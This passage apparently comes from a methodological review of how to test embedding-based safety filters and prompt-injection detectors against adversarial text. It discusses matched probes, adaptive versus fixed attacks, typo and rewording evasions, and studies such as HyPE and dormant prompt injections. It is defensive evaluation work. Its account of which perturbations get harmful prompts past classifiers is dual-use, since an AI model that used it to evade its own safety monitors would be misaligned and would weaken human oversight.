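In practice, linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings may not reach the same solution. Gemou and colleagues trained several on one set of frozen embeddings, varying only the random starting weights. They then moved each embedding in small steps, within a fixed distance, until the prediction changed or the search reached its step limit. The share of predictions that changed varied substantially between classifiers with similar accuracy. Training stopped once validation accuracy no longer improved, so the classifiers had probably not reached the common solution. A matched probe should therefore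 be trained until its weights settle.

The strength of the penalty matters even then. When Gemou and colleagues varied it, the average distance to the boundary changed and so did the share of flipped predictions, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Clean validation data therefore can't determine which penalty gives the fairest control. A sensible precaution is to fit the probe at several strengths that do about equally well on clean data and report the range of drops. If the probe's drop runs from 22 to 30 points across that range, the candidate's excess is anywhere from 1 to 9, and the single figure of 5 looks more precise than it is. (Gemou and colleagues moved the embeddings directly, and some of the points they reached may correspond to no real text, so the effect of the penalty on altered texts could be smaller.)

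### When to add a control with more capacity

An embedding can contain information that a linear probe cannot use. *One axis and two features*, a forum post about a small classifier built on MiniLM sentence embeddings, describes two independent features that share one direction. The sign of the coordinate along that direction gives one feature and its size gives the other. A linear probe finds only the first, while a boundary that can use squared coordinates finds both.

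For example, suppose half the harmful texts lie at −2 along some direction and half at +2, while the harmless texts lie near 0. A single threshold that flags none of the harmless texts can flag at most half of the harmful ones. Squaring the coordinate puts all the harmful texts at 4 and keeps the harmless texts near 0, so one threshold separates them perfectly.

A second control is worth adding if the candidate is linear, if the probe scores far below the candidate on clean text, or if both scores fall on adversarial text and the developer wants to know whether a more flexible boundary would have held up. It could be a random forest, a small neural network, or a logistic regression that also receives squares and products of the coordinates. For 384 coordinates, that last option adds 73,920 squares and pairwise products. More flexible controls overfit more easily, so a drop in the second control's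 score may only mean that it learned a fragile boundary.

### Floors, ceilings and unequal clean scores

If a classifier catches little on clean text, perturbation can't lower its TPR by much. David and colleagues trained their probe on 28 of 29 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On the seven datasets that contained both classes, its clean TPR averaged 38.9%, and typos lowered it by 3.5 points. On data like its training data, its clean TPR was 97.4%, and typos lowered it by 12.0 points. The probe had not become more robust, since datasets with high clean scores lost about as much as before, while those with low clean scores barely changed or even improved under perturbation.

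The excess drop is meaningless if both classifiers fall to the lowest possible score. If both perturbed scores in the worked example were 0%, the drops would be 92 and 90 points, and the excess of 2 points would just be the difference between the clean scores.

At the other end, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports a logistic regression probe that scored 0.998 out of 1 on 200 prompts. On a test this easy, a more elaborate detector can hardly score higher, and a mild perturbation may leave both near the maximum. The remedy for floor and ceiling effects is to apply the perturbation at several strengths and compare the classifiers where their scores are in the middle of the range.

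When the classifier and the probe have different clean scores, which one looks more robust can depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or relative to the clean score. In Ayub and Majumdar's grid of encoders and classifiers, the random forest seems to have caught about 56% of malicious prompts and logistic regression, the linear probe, about 32%. Suppose a perturbation reduced these rates to 20% and 5%. The forest would lose 9 more points than the probe (36 versus 27) but a smaller share of its clean score (64% versus 84%).

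The test report should include both figures, since neither is the single correct one. In the worked example they agree, since the candidate loses 34% of its catches and the probe loses 29%. The comparison can also be limited to the harmful texts that both classifiers caught in clean form, so that each starts at 100%. This is fairer, but it leaves out the hardest texts, so the drops no longer describe the full test set.

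### Ratios that use a single classifier

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ask the same question about image classifiers: does the weakness come from the encoder or from the classifier on top? They don't train a second classifier. They compare how much an attack changes the embedding f with how much it changes the vector of class scores l:

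D = mean(1 − cos(l, l′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′))

M = mean ‖l − l′‖ / mean ‖f − f′‖

D compares changes of direction and M compares distances. Across eight frozen encoders with linear classifiers, D explained 56% to 85% of the variation in how much accuracy fell, depending on the dataset. After fine-tuning, it explained 5% to 52%.

It is hard to tell from D whether the encoder or the classifier is at fault. In the paper's table, a ratio above 1.5 indicates that the encoder dominates, but in the discussion, a high D indicates that the classifier is unstable. The formula fits the discussion better, since a high D means that the scores turned more than the embedding did.

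The ratios are also a poor fit for safety filters. A filter usually outputs a single score, and the cosine between two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The numerator of D is then twice the share of scores that changed sign. Like the loss bound, M grows with the classifier's weights even when no verdict changes. Çağatan and colleagues present their interpretation as tentative and specific to a simple, one-step attack. The matched probe takes a little more work, but its result is in the same units as the filter's catch rate.

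Other work makes related swaps for different purposes. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) keeps the encoder and trains a deliberately vulnerable final layer to check that an attack can find weaknesses known to exist. *RobustSentEmbed* (2024) fits logistic regressions to the fixed embeddings of several encoders to compare the encoders.

### Fine-tuned encoders

If the developer fine-tuned the encoder for the safety task, they need two probes, one on the original encoder and one on the tuned encoder, both trained and tested on the same texts. The probe on the tuned encoder uses the same vectors as the candidate, and comparing it with the probe on the original encoder helps show whether the tuning caused the weakness.

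Suppose the probe on the original encoder drops 14 points, the probe on the tuned encoder drops 26, and the complete tuned system drops 31. A linear classifier then loses 12 more points on the tuned embeddings than on the original ones (26 − 14), and the system's own classifier adds an excess drop of 5 (31 − 26). The 12 points could have the same alternative explanations as any other drop that two classifiers share.

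Fine-tuning an encoder can raise or lower robustness. Nern and colleagues compared linear probes on frozen image encoders with fully fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10. With the encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. The encoder's sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93. With the ImageNet encoder, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%, and the sensitivity score fell from 15.7 to 12.6. They did not fit new probes to the tuned encoders. The final layer of their tuned networks was already linear, so a new probe would probably have behaved much like it, but many safety filters put a more complicated classifier on top of the encoder.

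Çağatan and colleagues' results also show why a probe on the original encoder can't replace one on the tuned encoder. They ranked their image encoders by how much accuracy each lost to attacks tailored to individual images. The ranking on ImageNet correlated well with the ranking for linear probes on other datasets (0.79), but hardly at all with the ranking after fine-tuning (0.12). For attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image, both rank correlations were high, at 0.83 for probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

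If comparing the two probes suggests that the tuned encoder is at fault, a developer can look for the problem inside it. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) does this for toxicity classifiers by switching off attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. It identifies the heads whose removal reduces the loss on attacked texts, switches off the worst of them without retraining, and measures accuracy again on clean and attacked texts.

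## What it means to give two classifiers the same attack

When only one of two classifiers fails, it may be because the attack was built against that classifier alone. "The same attack" can mean the same altered texts or the same effort spent altering texts for each classifier, and these two meanings can lead to opposite results.

### Four designs

| Design | Where the altered texts come from | What the comparison measures |
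|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | One collection, made without either classifier, goes to both. | How each classifier handles alterations that already exist |
| Encoder-only attack | A search picks texts by how they move the embedding, with no classifier in the loop. | How each classifier handles extreme movements of the vectors they share |
| Separate attacks | A search runs against each classifier, with equal queries and edits. | How easily an attacker can fool each one |
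| Cross-table | Texts made against each classifier also go to the other. | Whether the two have the same weak points |

A fixed set of texts suits a developer who wants to know why certain texts got through. An encoder-only attack is the practical counterpart of the worst-case displacement in the loss theorem. It is designed to favour neither classifier, but the largest displacement may not be the most damaging, so a classifier that withstands this attack may still be vulnerable to a targeted one.

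### Keeping only the texts that fool one classifier

Building the test set from the candidate's failures is an easy way to get a false result. Suppose a developer alters 1,000 harmful texts, and the candidate and the probe each miss 20% of them, independently of each other. The two are equally robust. Each misses 200 texts, and they share 40 of those misses. On a test set made up of the candidate's 200 misses, the candidate would miss every text and the probe would miss only 40, so the probe would wrongly appear more robust.

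If the developer keeps only the 200 texts that fooled the candidate, the candidate misses 100% of them and the probe misses 40, or 20%. This 80-point gap comes entirely from selecting texts that fooled the candidate. Keeping only the texts that fooled the probe would produce the same gap in the other direction.

Two classifiers that use the same embeddings will rarely fail independently. If they shared 150 of their 200 misses, the probe would miss 75% of the selected texts and the false gap would be 25 points. The gap therefore measures how much the failures overlap and does not show which classifier fails more often.

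A search that tries several versions of each text and keeps one that fools the candidate makes the same selection, but less visibly. If each version has a 20% chance of fooling the candidate, at least one of ten versions will fool it for 89% of texts, while the probe will still miss only 20% of the versions kept.

Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this kind of bias on language benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each of 18 language models in turn as the "adversary", removed the test questions that simple classifiers on that model's embeddings got right, and tested all 18 models on the remaining questions. On one benchmark, most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Models built from the same pretrained model as the adversary did worse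 than the others, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of adversary.

Some of the reshuffling may be noise. Phang and colleagues point out that the filtered scores on two of the four benchmarks were near chance and so close together that a few questions could change a model's rank. The result still matters for a matched probe, because the probe shares the candidate's encoder. Texts selected against the candidate will probably hurt the probe more than they would hurt a classifier on a different encoder, but less than they hurt the candidate.

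### Equal effort

Attacking each classifier separately avoids this selection, because each is tested on texts written to fool it. The comparison is fair only if the attacker gets the same number of attempts against each classifier and the same freedom to edit the texts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an unequal comparison between two attacks on chatbots. A study had reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 responses per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the older attack got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 of them will include at least one harmful response 98% of the time. Because the two percentages measured different things, they didn't establish that the new attack was better.

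A safety classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. The attacker's success depends on how many different versions of the text they may try. If each version has a 2% chance of getting through, an attacker will succeed on 18% of texts with 10 versions and 64% with 50. Two identical classifiers would therefore look about 45 percentage points apart if one faced 10 versions of each text and the other faced 50.

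The limits on how an attack may edit text matter as much. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) re-examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms. The newer attack had the higher reported success rate, but it also allowed looser synonyms. Under the same strict limits, the older attack's search method succeeded on 12.0% of texts and the newer one's on 10.6%, but the older method needed about 4,430 queries per text, compared with 27 for the newer one.

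If a test includes several attacks, averaging the results across them can hide a difference between classifiers. Suppose two attacks each fool the candidate on 20 of 100 texts and the probe on 20. The attacks fool the candidate on two separate sets of texts, but they fool the probe on the same 20. Both classifiers have the same failure rate under each attack, yet an attacker who can use both attacks gets 40 texts past the candidate and 20 past the probe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends scoring each example by the attack that works best on it, and comparing defences on that basis.

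### Reading a cross-table

Suppose a developer runs equal attacks on both classifiers, shows every altered text to both, and gets these (invented) shares of harmful texts missed:

| Texts made against | Candidate misses | Probe misses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 45% | 25% |
| Probe | 20% | 50% |

The candidate would look 20 points worse than the probe if we ran only the attack on the candidate, and 30 points better if we ran only the attack on the probe. The fair comparison is between the results of the two direct attacks, 45% and 50%, which are close.

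The other two cells show how well the texts transfer. Both should be compared with the clean miss rates. If the probe already misses 10% of unaltered texts, the attack on the candidate raises the probe's miss rate by 15 points. High transfer suggests a weakness in something the classifiers share, such as the encoder or the training data. Low transfer suggests that the embeddings still separate many of the altered texts from harmless ones, provided the false alarm rate stays at 1%.

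The table can also show that the direct attack on the candidate is weak, which would be the case if texts made against the probe fooled the candidate more often than texts made against the candidate itself. Carlini and colleagues recommend this check because some classifiers give a search little guidance even though they aren't robust. A random forest could be one of them, because its score changes in jumps. Carlini and colleagues suggest making the transferred examples on a model that is trained on the same data as the defended one and is as similar to it as possible. A matched probe fits that description well.

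The developer can also use the probe to test the attack. If a search fails against both the candidate and a plain logistic regression, the developer should suspect that the search is weak before crediting either classifier with robustness.

### Why a fixed set overstates robustness

A fixed set of adversarial texts contains texts that fooled an earlier system or that someone thought of at the time. A new classifier has its own weaknesses, and a real attacker can search for them, but the set may contain few texts that exploit them.

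Carlini and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it takes account of how the defence works. They write that "an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks is of very limited utility", and advise developers to assume that the attacker knows the system. Their guidance grew out of work on images, where defences had repeatedly passed their authors' tests and then failed tests by others. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then tailored a separate attack to each of thirteen published defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* likewise reports that most proposed defences eventually proved ineffective against stronger attacks.

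A fixed set of adversarial texts can therefore show that a classifier is weak, but not that it is robust. If the classifier misses 30% of the texts, an attacker can succeed at least that often by reusing them. If it misses 2%, its miss rate under a targeted attack could be 2% or 90%.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested monitors that need little compute because they reuse a language model's internal activations. The better linear probes detected requests for help with biological weapons about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 questions in various disguises and 2,500 prompts from people who had been attacking other classifiers. The researchers warn that, for adaptive attacks, they "have not studied the robustness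 of any of the classifiers in this paper".

They add that the probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are inside the model that the attacker is already testing. The selection error may also have affected the comparison, because the 2,500 prompts were successes against a system guarded by separate classifiers. If those prompts exploit weaknesses that separate classifiers share, the set is harder for the separate classifiers in the comparison than for the linear probes. The results don't show whether this effect exists or how large it is.

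### HyPE, a detector with a hyperbolic boundary

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly all of these designs on one detector, HyPE, which screens prompts for image generators. Its embeddings come from HySAC, an encoder that other researchers had trained on safe and unsafe pairs of images and captions. HySAC places texts in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like hierarchies. HyPE learns only one number, a radius R, from harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose embedding lies further than R from a fixed centre.

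Maljkovic and colleagues ran a rewording attack independently against HyPE and four other detectors. They used strength settings of 0.4 and 0.6, which control how much of the prompt the attack rewords. ViSU contains paired harmful and safe prompts, and the other two datasets contain only harmful ones.

| Detector | ViSU caught, clean | ViSU caught, 0.4 / 0.6 | I2P* attack success, 0.4 / 0.6 | NSFW56k attack success, 0.4 / 0.6 |
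|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% / 58% | 51% / 65% | 27% / 32% |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% / 57% | 72% / 81% | 82% / 85% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 0% / 0% | 92% / 93% | 92% / 92% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
| Latent Guard | 52% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 97% | 94% / 97% |

HyPE has the best score under attack in every column. On ViSU, with equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, the reported precision at strength 0.4 implies that HyPE flagged about 2% of safe prompts and its closest rival, NSFW-Classifier, flagged about 35%.

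The drops are less one-sided. On ViSU, HyPE lost 31 points at strength 0.4 and NSFW-Classifier lost 15. On NSFW56k, NSFW-Classifier had the larger drop, because both caught at least 95% of the clean prompts but the attack succeeded far more often against NSFW-Classifier. Maljkovic and colleagues report the strength of the attack but not the number of queries, so it is hard to judge whether the attacker put equal effort into both classifiers.

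These results also don't show that hyperbolic geometry made HyPE robust. The detectors differ in encoder, training data and classifier, and none of the four compared with HyPE is a flat classifier on HySAC's embeddings. The only flat control is a similar one-class detector on CLIP, a different encoder, and it was tested only on clean ViSU. Its published scores are also inconsistent, because a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.96 give an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of about 0.15, not the 0.66 in the table. At that recall, an F1 of 0.66 would require a precision of about 0.50, which would mean the control flagged nearly every prompt in this balanced dataset, safe or harmful.

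If so, the control probably failed on clean text because of the classifier. In another comparison on a mix of datasets, 78% of a CLIP embedding's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, compared with 91% for HySAC. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain much information that a single radius doesn't capture.

The formulas in the paper allow a stronger conclusion, which Maljkovic and colleagues do not draw. Split an embedding into its first coordinate x₀ and the vector s of all the others. In their version of hyperbolic space, with curvature setting K,

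x₀ = √(1/K + ‖s‖²)

distance from the centre = (1/√K) · arccosh(√K · x₀)

Both quantities rise whenever the ordinary length ‖s‖ rises. Flagging prompts at a hyperbolic distance above R is therefore the same as flagging prompts with

‖s‖ > sinh(√K · R) / √K

With K = 1 and R = 1.6, the cut-off is a length of 2.38. A flat classifier that measures the length of s and uses this cut-off classifies every prompt the same way HyPE does, attacked or not. So the hyperbolic distance in the classifier can't be the reason HyPE is robust. If the geometry helps, it helps through the encoder, and testing that would require a flat encoder with the same safety training.

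The HyPE results also show why the goal of an encoder-only attack matters. One of the fixed sets, adv-MMA, came from a search against HySAC alone for disguised prompts whose embeddings match those of openly harmful ones. Such prompts can get past a filter that checks the words, but their embeddings stay in the region HyPE already treats as harmful. HyPE caught 93% of them, compared with 92% of the corresponding clean prompts. This result doesn't show how well HyPE works when an attack moves embeddings towards the harmless region.

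A further attack did that with full knowledge of HyPE's boundary. As Maljkovic and colleagues gave more weight to evasion, the share of prompts HyPE caught fell from 99% to 35% and then to 12%. They ran this attack only on HyPE, so the results can't be used to rank the detectors. They also argue that the prompts that got through had lost most of their harmful intent. They support this with example prompts and generated images but don't report how many prompts it applies to, so the 12% could mean that HyPE missed many harmful prompts or that most of the prompts it passed were no longer harmful.

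### Whether the altered texts are still harmful

Selecting altered texts that get past a classifier also selects for texts that have become harmless. Suppose 5 of 100 altered texts have become harmless, and the classifier correctly passes all 5 but wrongly passes 19 (20%) of the other 95. The harmless texts are only 5% of the altered texts but 21% of the 24 apparent evasions. Phang and colleagues observed a similar effect when their filtering kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

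Morris and colleagues showed how much loose limits on an attack can inflate its success rate. They asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes made by two synonym attacks preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that they proposed. In one altered film review, a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". They then tightened the newer attack's limits until people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check. Its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets, including from 86.6% to 10.6% on film-review sentences.

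These results are from 2020 and concern word swaps, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current rewording by language models. The check is still needed, but a safety test should instead judge whether the altered text is still a request for the harmful thing. Grammar and natural style don't matter if a chatbot will act on a garbled request. For an image generator, the surest check is whether it still produces the harmful image.

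Human labels are the usual reference. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who had not written the altered texts judged whether the changes had flipped the sentiment. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also had people label the original texts, which gives a baseline for the mistakes people make on unaltered text. If people recognise 95% of the originals as harmful and 80% of the altered versions, the alterations account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement.

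A language model can judge many more texts, but its errors may differ between attacks. If α is the true share of altered texts that are still harmful, the share that the judge calls harmful is on average

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR and FPR are the judge's own rates. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula for judges of chatbot responses. In their example, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because its mistakes run in different directions. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack. In a comparison with a matched probe, the developer should therefore have people label a sample of the texts made against the candidate and another of those made against the probe.

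Scoring similarity with a sentence encoder takes even less effort, and attacks often use such a score to screen out changes of meaning. Morris and colleagues had to raise the required cosine similarity to 0.98 before people agreed that the meaning was preserved. If the developer of an embedding-based filter screens with the encoder under test, or a closely related one, the screen also removes the texts whose embeddings moved furthest. Those include the harmful texts that the encoder represents badly, and without them both classifiers will look more robust than they are.

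## What happens when one part is changed and the rest is held fixed

A matched probe changes only the classifier and keeps the embeddings, training data and altered texts the same. A developer can also keep the type of classifier and change the embedding, or keep both and change only the training texts. Published studies of safety classifiers seldom change one part at a time. The typo study by David and colleagues comes closest, because it makes each of these changes on the same language model.

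### How far a typo moves the vector

David and colleagues first measured how far a typo moves a model's activations, without using a classifier. In 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the activations of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) before and after. At the altered token, the activation vector rotated by 43° to 56° on average and kept about the same length. The effect was local, and ten tokens later the rotation was below 15% of its original size.

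A single-position probe reads only the last token of the user's message, so what matters to it is the rotation there. For Llama, single alterations had these effects:

| Alteration | Distance from the last token | Rotation at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Final question mark replaced by a full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
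| Final question mark replaced by an unusual symbol | 1 token | 26.4° |

For embeddings of length 1, a rotation of 4.7° is a displacement of 0.08 and one of 26.4° is a displacement of 0.46. The paper's discussion says the last-token vector itself rotates by 43° to 56°, which doesn't fit these measurements. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a Zenity Labs post about the same work, concludes that one typo moves a prompt's representation more than a change of subject does, because two unrelated prompts are only 34.6° apart. But the 34.6° is measured between last-token vectors, so the fair comparison for a typo ten tokens earlier is 4.7°, or 14% of that distance.

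A typo probably turns the last-token vector more in a short prompt, since less text separates the typo from the end. In the four examples that David and colleagues print, all under 30 words, the vector turned by 31° to 46°.

### The same vector with another classifier

The classifier tests used the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 168,440 texts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean texts and tested it on texts with several everyday slips, such as mistyped letters, a misplaced capital or the wrong final punctuation. The slips averaged 3.3 character edits per text.

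The probe's TPR at 1% FPR fell 12 points, from 97.4% to 85.4%, but at 5% FPR it fell only 2.8 points. The drop in AUROC from 0.9980 to 0.9925 is small, but it means that the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose almost fourfold, from 0.20% to 0.75%.

The small neural network on the same vector did no better. It lost 12.5 points, so the result belongs in the row of the outcome table where both classifiers fall. The cause could be the vector, the clean training data or the altered texts.

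The alterations seem to have mostly preserved the prompts' intent. A language model compared the replies of all three models to clean and altered versions of 100 prompts, and judged the intent preserved in 94.6% of 594 pairs. That figure combines about 99% for everyday slips and about 91% for a harsher test with typos in every second word.

Of the harmful prompts to Llama, the model the probe reads, 48 of 49 kept their intent in each case. Lost intent therefore probably explains little of the 12-point drop. However, one failure in 49 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 11%, and the prompts came from only two of the 29 datasets.

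### The same activations with another way of pooling

David and colleagues also trained four classifiers that use vectors from more than one token. They tested all five classifiers on the everyday slips, which cluster near the end of the message, and on typos in every second word, which alter about half the content words. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

| Readout | What it does with the token vectors | Slips near the end | Typos in every second word |
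|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reads the last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of last 16 | Averages the last 16 tokens, then applies a linear classifier | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Full-sequence network | Applies a small network to every token and takes a plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention pooling | Applies a small network to every token and takes a learned weighted average | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | Applies a small network to every token and keeps the highest values | −0.5 | −3.9 |

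The full-sequence network went from the smallest loss to by far the largest. David and colleagues explain this by dilution. Suppose a message has 40 tokens and a typo lowers the score of each token it touches by 4. Altering two tokens lowers the plain average score by only 0.2, but altering 20 lowers it by 2.0. A weighted average that gives those 20 tokens a tenth of the total weight falls by only 0.4. Attention pooling can learn such weights.

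The full-sequence network and attention pooling take the same token activations as input, and both have 100 hidden units and use the same training settings. The 13-point gap between them therefore probably comes from how they combine the tokens.

Plain averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier on the mean of the last 16 tokens also uses a plain average and lost only 4.5 points. That classifier uses fewer tokens than the full-sequence network, has no hidden layer and trained for much longer. The study doesn't include a linear classifier on the plain average of all tokens, which would have helped show whether the averaging or the network caused the larger loss.

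The ranking may not carry over to other data either. On datasets left out of training, the typos in every second word lowered TPR by 5.1 points for the full-sequence network, 6.2 for MultiMax and 2.5 for attention pooling. All five classifiers averaged less than 50% TPR on those datasets even before the typos, so their TPR had less room to fall.

### Where to cut the pipeline

To say that the encoder or the classifier failed, a developer has to decide where one ends and the other begins. With internal activations there are two natural places to cut, before the pooling and after it. (Choosing the last token counts as a simple form of pooling.) The choice changes the diagnosis of the same 12-point loss:

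| Where the encoder ends | Classifiers compared | Points lost to slips near the end | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the last-token vector | Linear probe and neural network, both on that vector | 12.0 and 12.5 | The classifiers share a weakness, perhaps in the encoder |
| At the activations of all tokens | Last-token linear probe and attention pooling | 12.0 and 0.5 | The encoder still separates the classes, and the readout is at fault |

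Both diagnoses are correct. The typos damaged the last-token vector, while the activations as a whole kept nearly everything a classifier needed.

With typos in every second word, the full-sequence network lost 16.8 points, while attention pooling lost only 3.8 on the same input. The interpretation again depends on whether pooling counts as part of the classifier or the encoder. If it is part of the classifier, the difference shows that the full-sequence network caused its larger loss. If it is part of the encoder, the two classifiers received different embeddings, so the comparison provides little evidence about the final classifier.

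A matched probe reads the same vector as the candidate, so the cut between the fixed part and the changed part comes after pooling. This suits sentence encoders because they usually have pooling built in, and a developer who gets embeddings from an outside provider may have no access to anything earlier. With internal activations, the developer can usually change the reading position or the pooling, which takes far less work than replacing the language model. It then makes sense to test with the cut before these choices as well as after them, and to report which cut each result refers to.

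Learned pooling makes the cut after the pooling less clean. Attention weights are trained together with the final classifier, so the candidate has partly shaped the vector that a matched probe would read. Fine-tuned encoders raise the same problem, and the same remedy should work: fit one probe to the learned pooled vector and another to a fixed average of the same activations. If only the first probe falls on altered text, the learned pooling is the likely culprit. (This test is an extension of the matched-probe design, and none of the studies discussed here ran it.)

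### Changing the training texts or the reading position

David and colleagues tried two repairs that keep the linear probe. Each changes a single part, so the repairs also work as diagnostic experiments.

The first comparison changes only the training texts. Retraining the probe on texts with random combinations of slips raised its TPR on the altered test texts from 85.4% to 93.8%. Its TPR on clean texts stayed at about 97.5%, so the drop from clean to altered texts shrank from 12.0 points to 3.7. The test was fairly easy, because four of its five kinds of slip also appeared in training.

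The second repair changes the vector the probe reads. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, a general reminder to answer completely and accurately. The probe reads the last token of this suffix, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. The system then discards the suffix, so the model's reply is unaffected. A probe trained at this position with the same data and settings caught 99.3% of clean malicious texts and 98.7% of altered ones, a loss of 0.6 points. David and colleagues call this an order of magnitude better than retraining on altered texts, though the loss after retraining was closer to six times as large.

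The suffix adds less than 4 milliseconds to a single request, but 71 to 135 milliseconds when the system processes 32 requests together. Putting the suffix in a separate system message, instead of at the end of the user's message, roughly halved the remaining rotation at the same distance from the typo, so distance is not the only reason the suffix works.

Together with the neural network's result at the old position, this makes the reading position the likely main cause of the 12-point loss.

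This conclusion covers only a narrow set of conditions. David and colleagues tested both repairs on slips near the end of the message, but not on typos in every second word, which leave less clean text between the damage and the end. On datasets left out of training, the suffix didn't reduce the loss, which was 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. However, the probe caught about 43% of altered malicious texts with the suffix, compared with 35% without it.

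All the classifier results also come from one layer of one model, and nobody chose the typos to fool a particular classifier. Zenity Labs rank the movement of the activations as the most trustworthy finding and warn that the practical figures change on unfamiliar datasets.

### When fine-tuning introduces the fault

In the typo study, the language model stayed frozen. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe a fault that appeared while the encoder itself was being trained in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They study prompt injections that lie dormant in a document until something the user says or does triggers them. Existing detectors had not been trained on such attacks, so the researchers retrained three of them.

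Two of the three detectors, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, are text encoders with 279 million and 184 million parameters, all of which Szczepaniak and colleagues fine-tuned. The third, *PIShield* (2025), is a logistic regression on the last-token activation of a frozen language model, taken from the layer that works best on validation data. The researchers used layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B and refitted only the regression's 4,097 parameters. They trained all three detectors on the same 31,998 documents and tested them on the same 8,002, with a threshold of 0.5. Each malicious document was an ordinary text with an instruction inserted in the middle.

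| Detector | False positives, all harmless texts | False positives, Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, as released | 0.1% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard, as released | 1.4% | 0% |
| PIGuard, fine-tuned | 4.9% | 39.2% |
| *PIShield*, as released | 48.0% | 0% |
| *PIShield*, refitted | 1.0% | 0.3% |

For the two text encoders, the rows differ only in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning caused the false alarms on Wikipedia. Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate there was 0% after the first pass through the training data, 31.1% after the second and 47.2% after the third. Its overall F1 score rose slightly over the same period, so a developer who chose the version with the best F1 would have chosen the one that flagged harmless Wikipedia text most often.

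Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning whole encoders causes the fault, and that a small linear classifier on frozen features can't learn it. Their comparison doesn't establish the second part, because the refitted classifier uses features from an 8-billion-parameter model and so differs from the other two detectors in its encoder as well as in how it was trained. A logistic regression on the frozen embeddings of Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard would have kept the encoder the same. If it had raised few false alarms on Wikipedia, the case against fine-tuning would be much stronger.

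The Wikipedia figures also allow another explanation, because the later passes made the detector flag more text of every kind but hardly improved its ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones. Averaged over dormant attacks and ordinary immediate ones, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 29% of attacks in Wikipedia texts after the first pass, 62% after the second and 78% after the third. Subtracting the false positive rates leaves 29, 31 and 31 percentage points.

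This pattern would arise if the encoder never received many of the inserted instructions. Both text encoders read at most 256 tokens per document, and the Wikipedia articles in another of the paper's experiments have a median length of 979 words. Truncation would remove an instruction in the middle of such an article, so the encoder would process only the harmless part of a harmful text.

The refitted classifier's results make it harder to believe that the 256-token limit cut off the instructions. That classifier had the same limit and caught every attack in Wikipedia texts. If the instructions had been missing from its input too, the harmful and harmless texts would have overlapped too much for it to catch them all. Either the articles in this test were short, or the detectors received different parts of them. If they received different parts, the test would be partly at fault.

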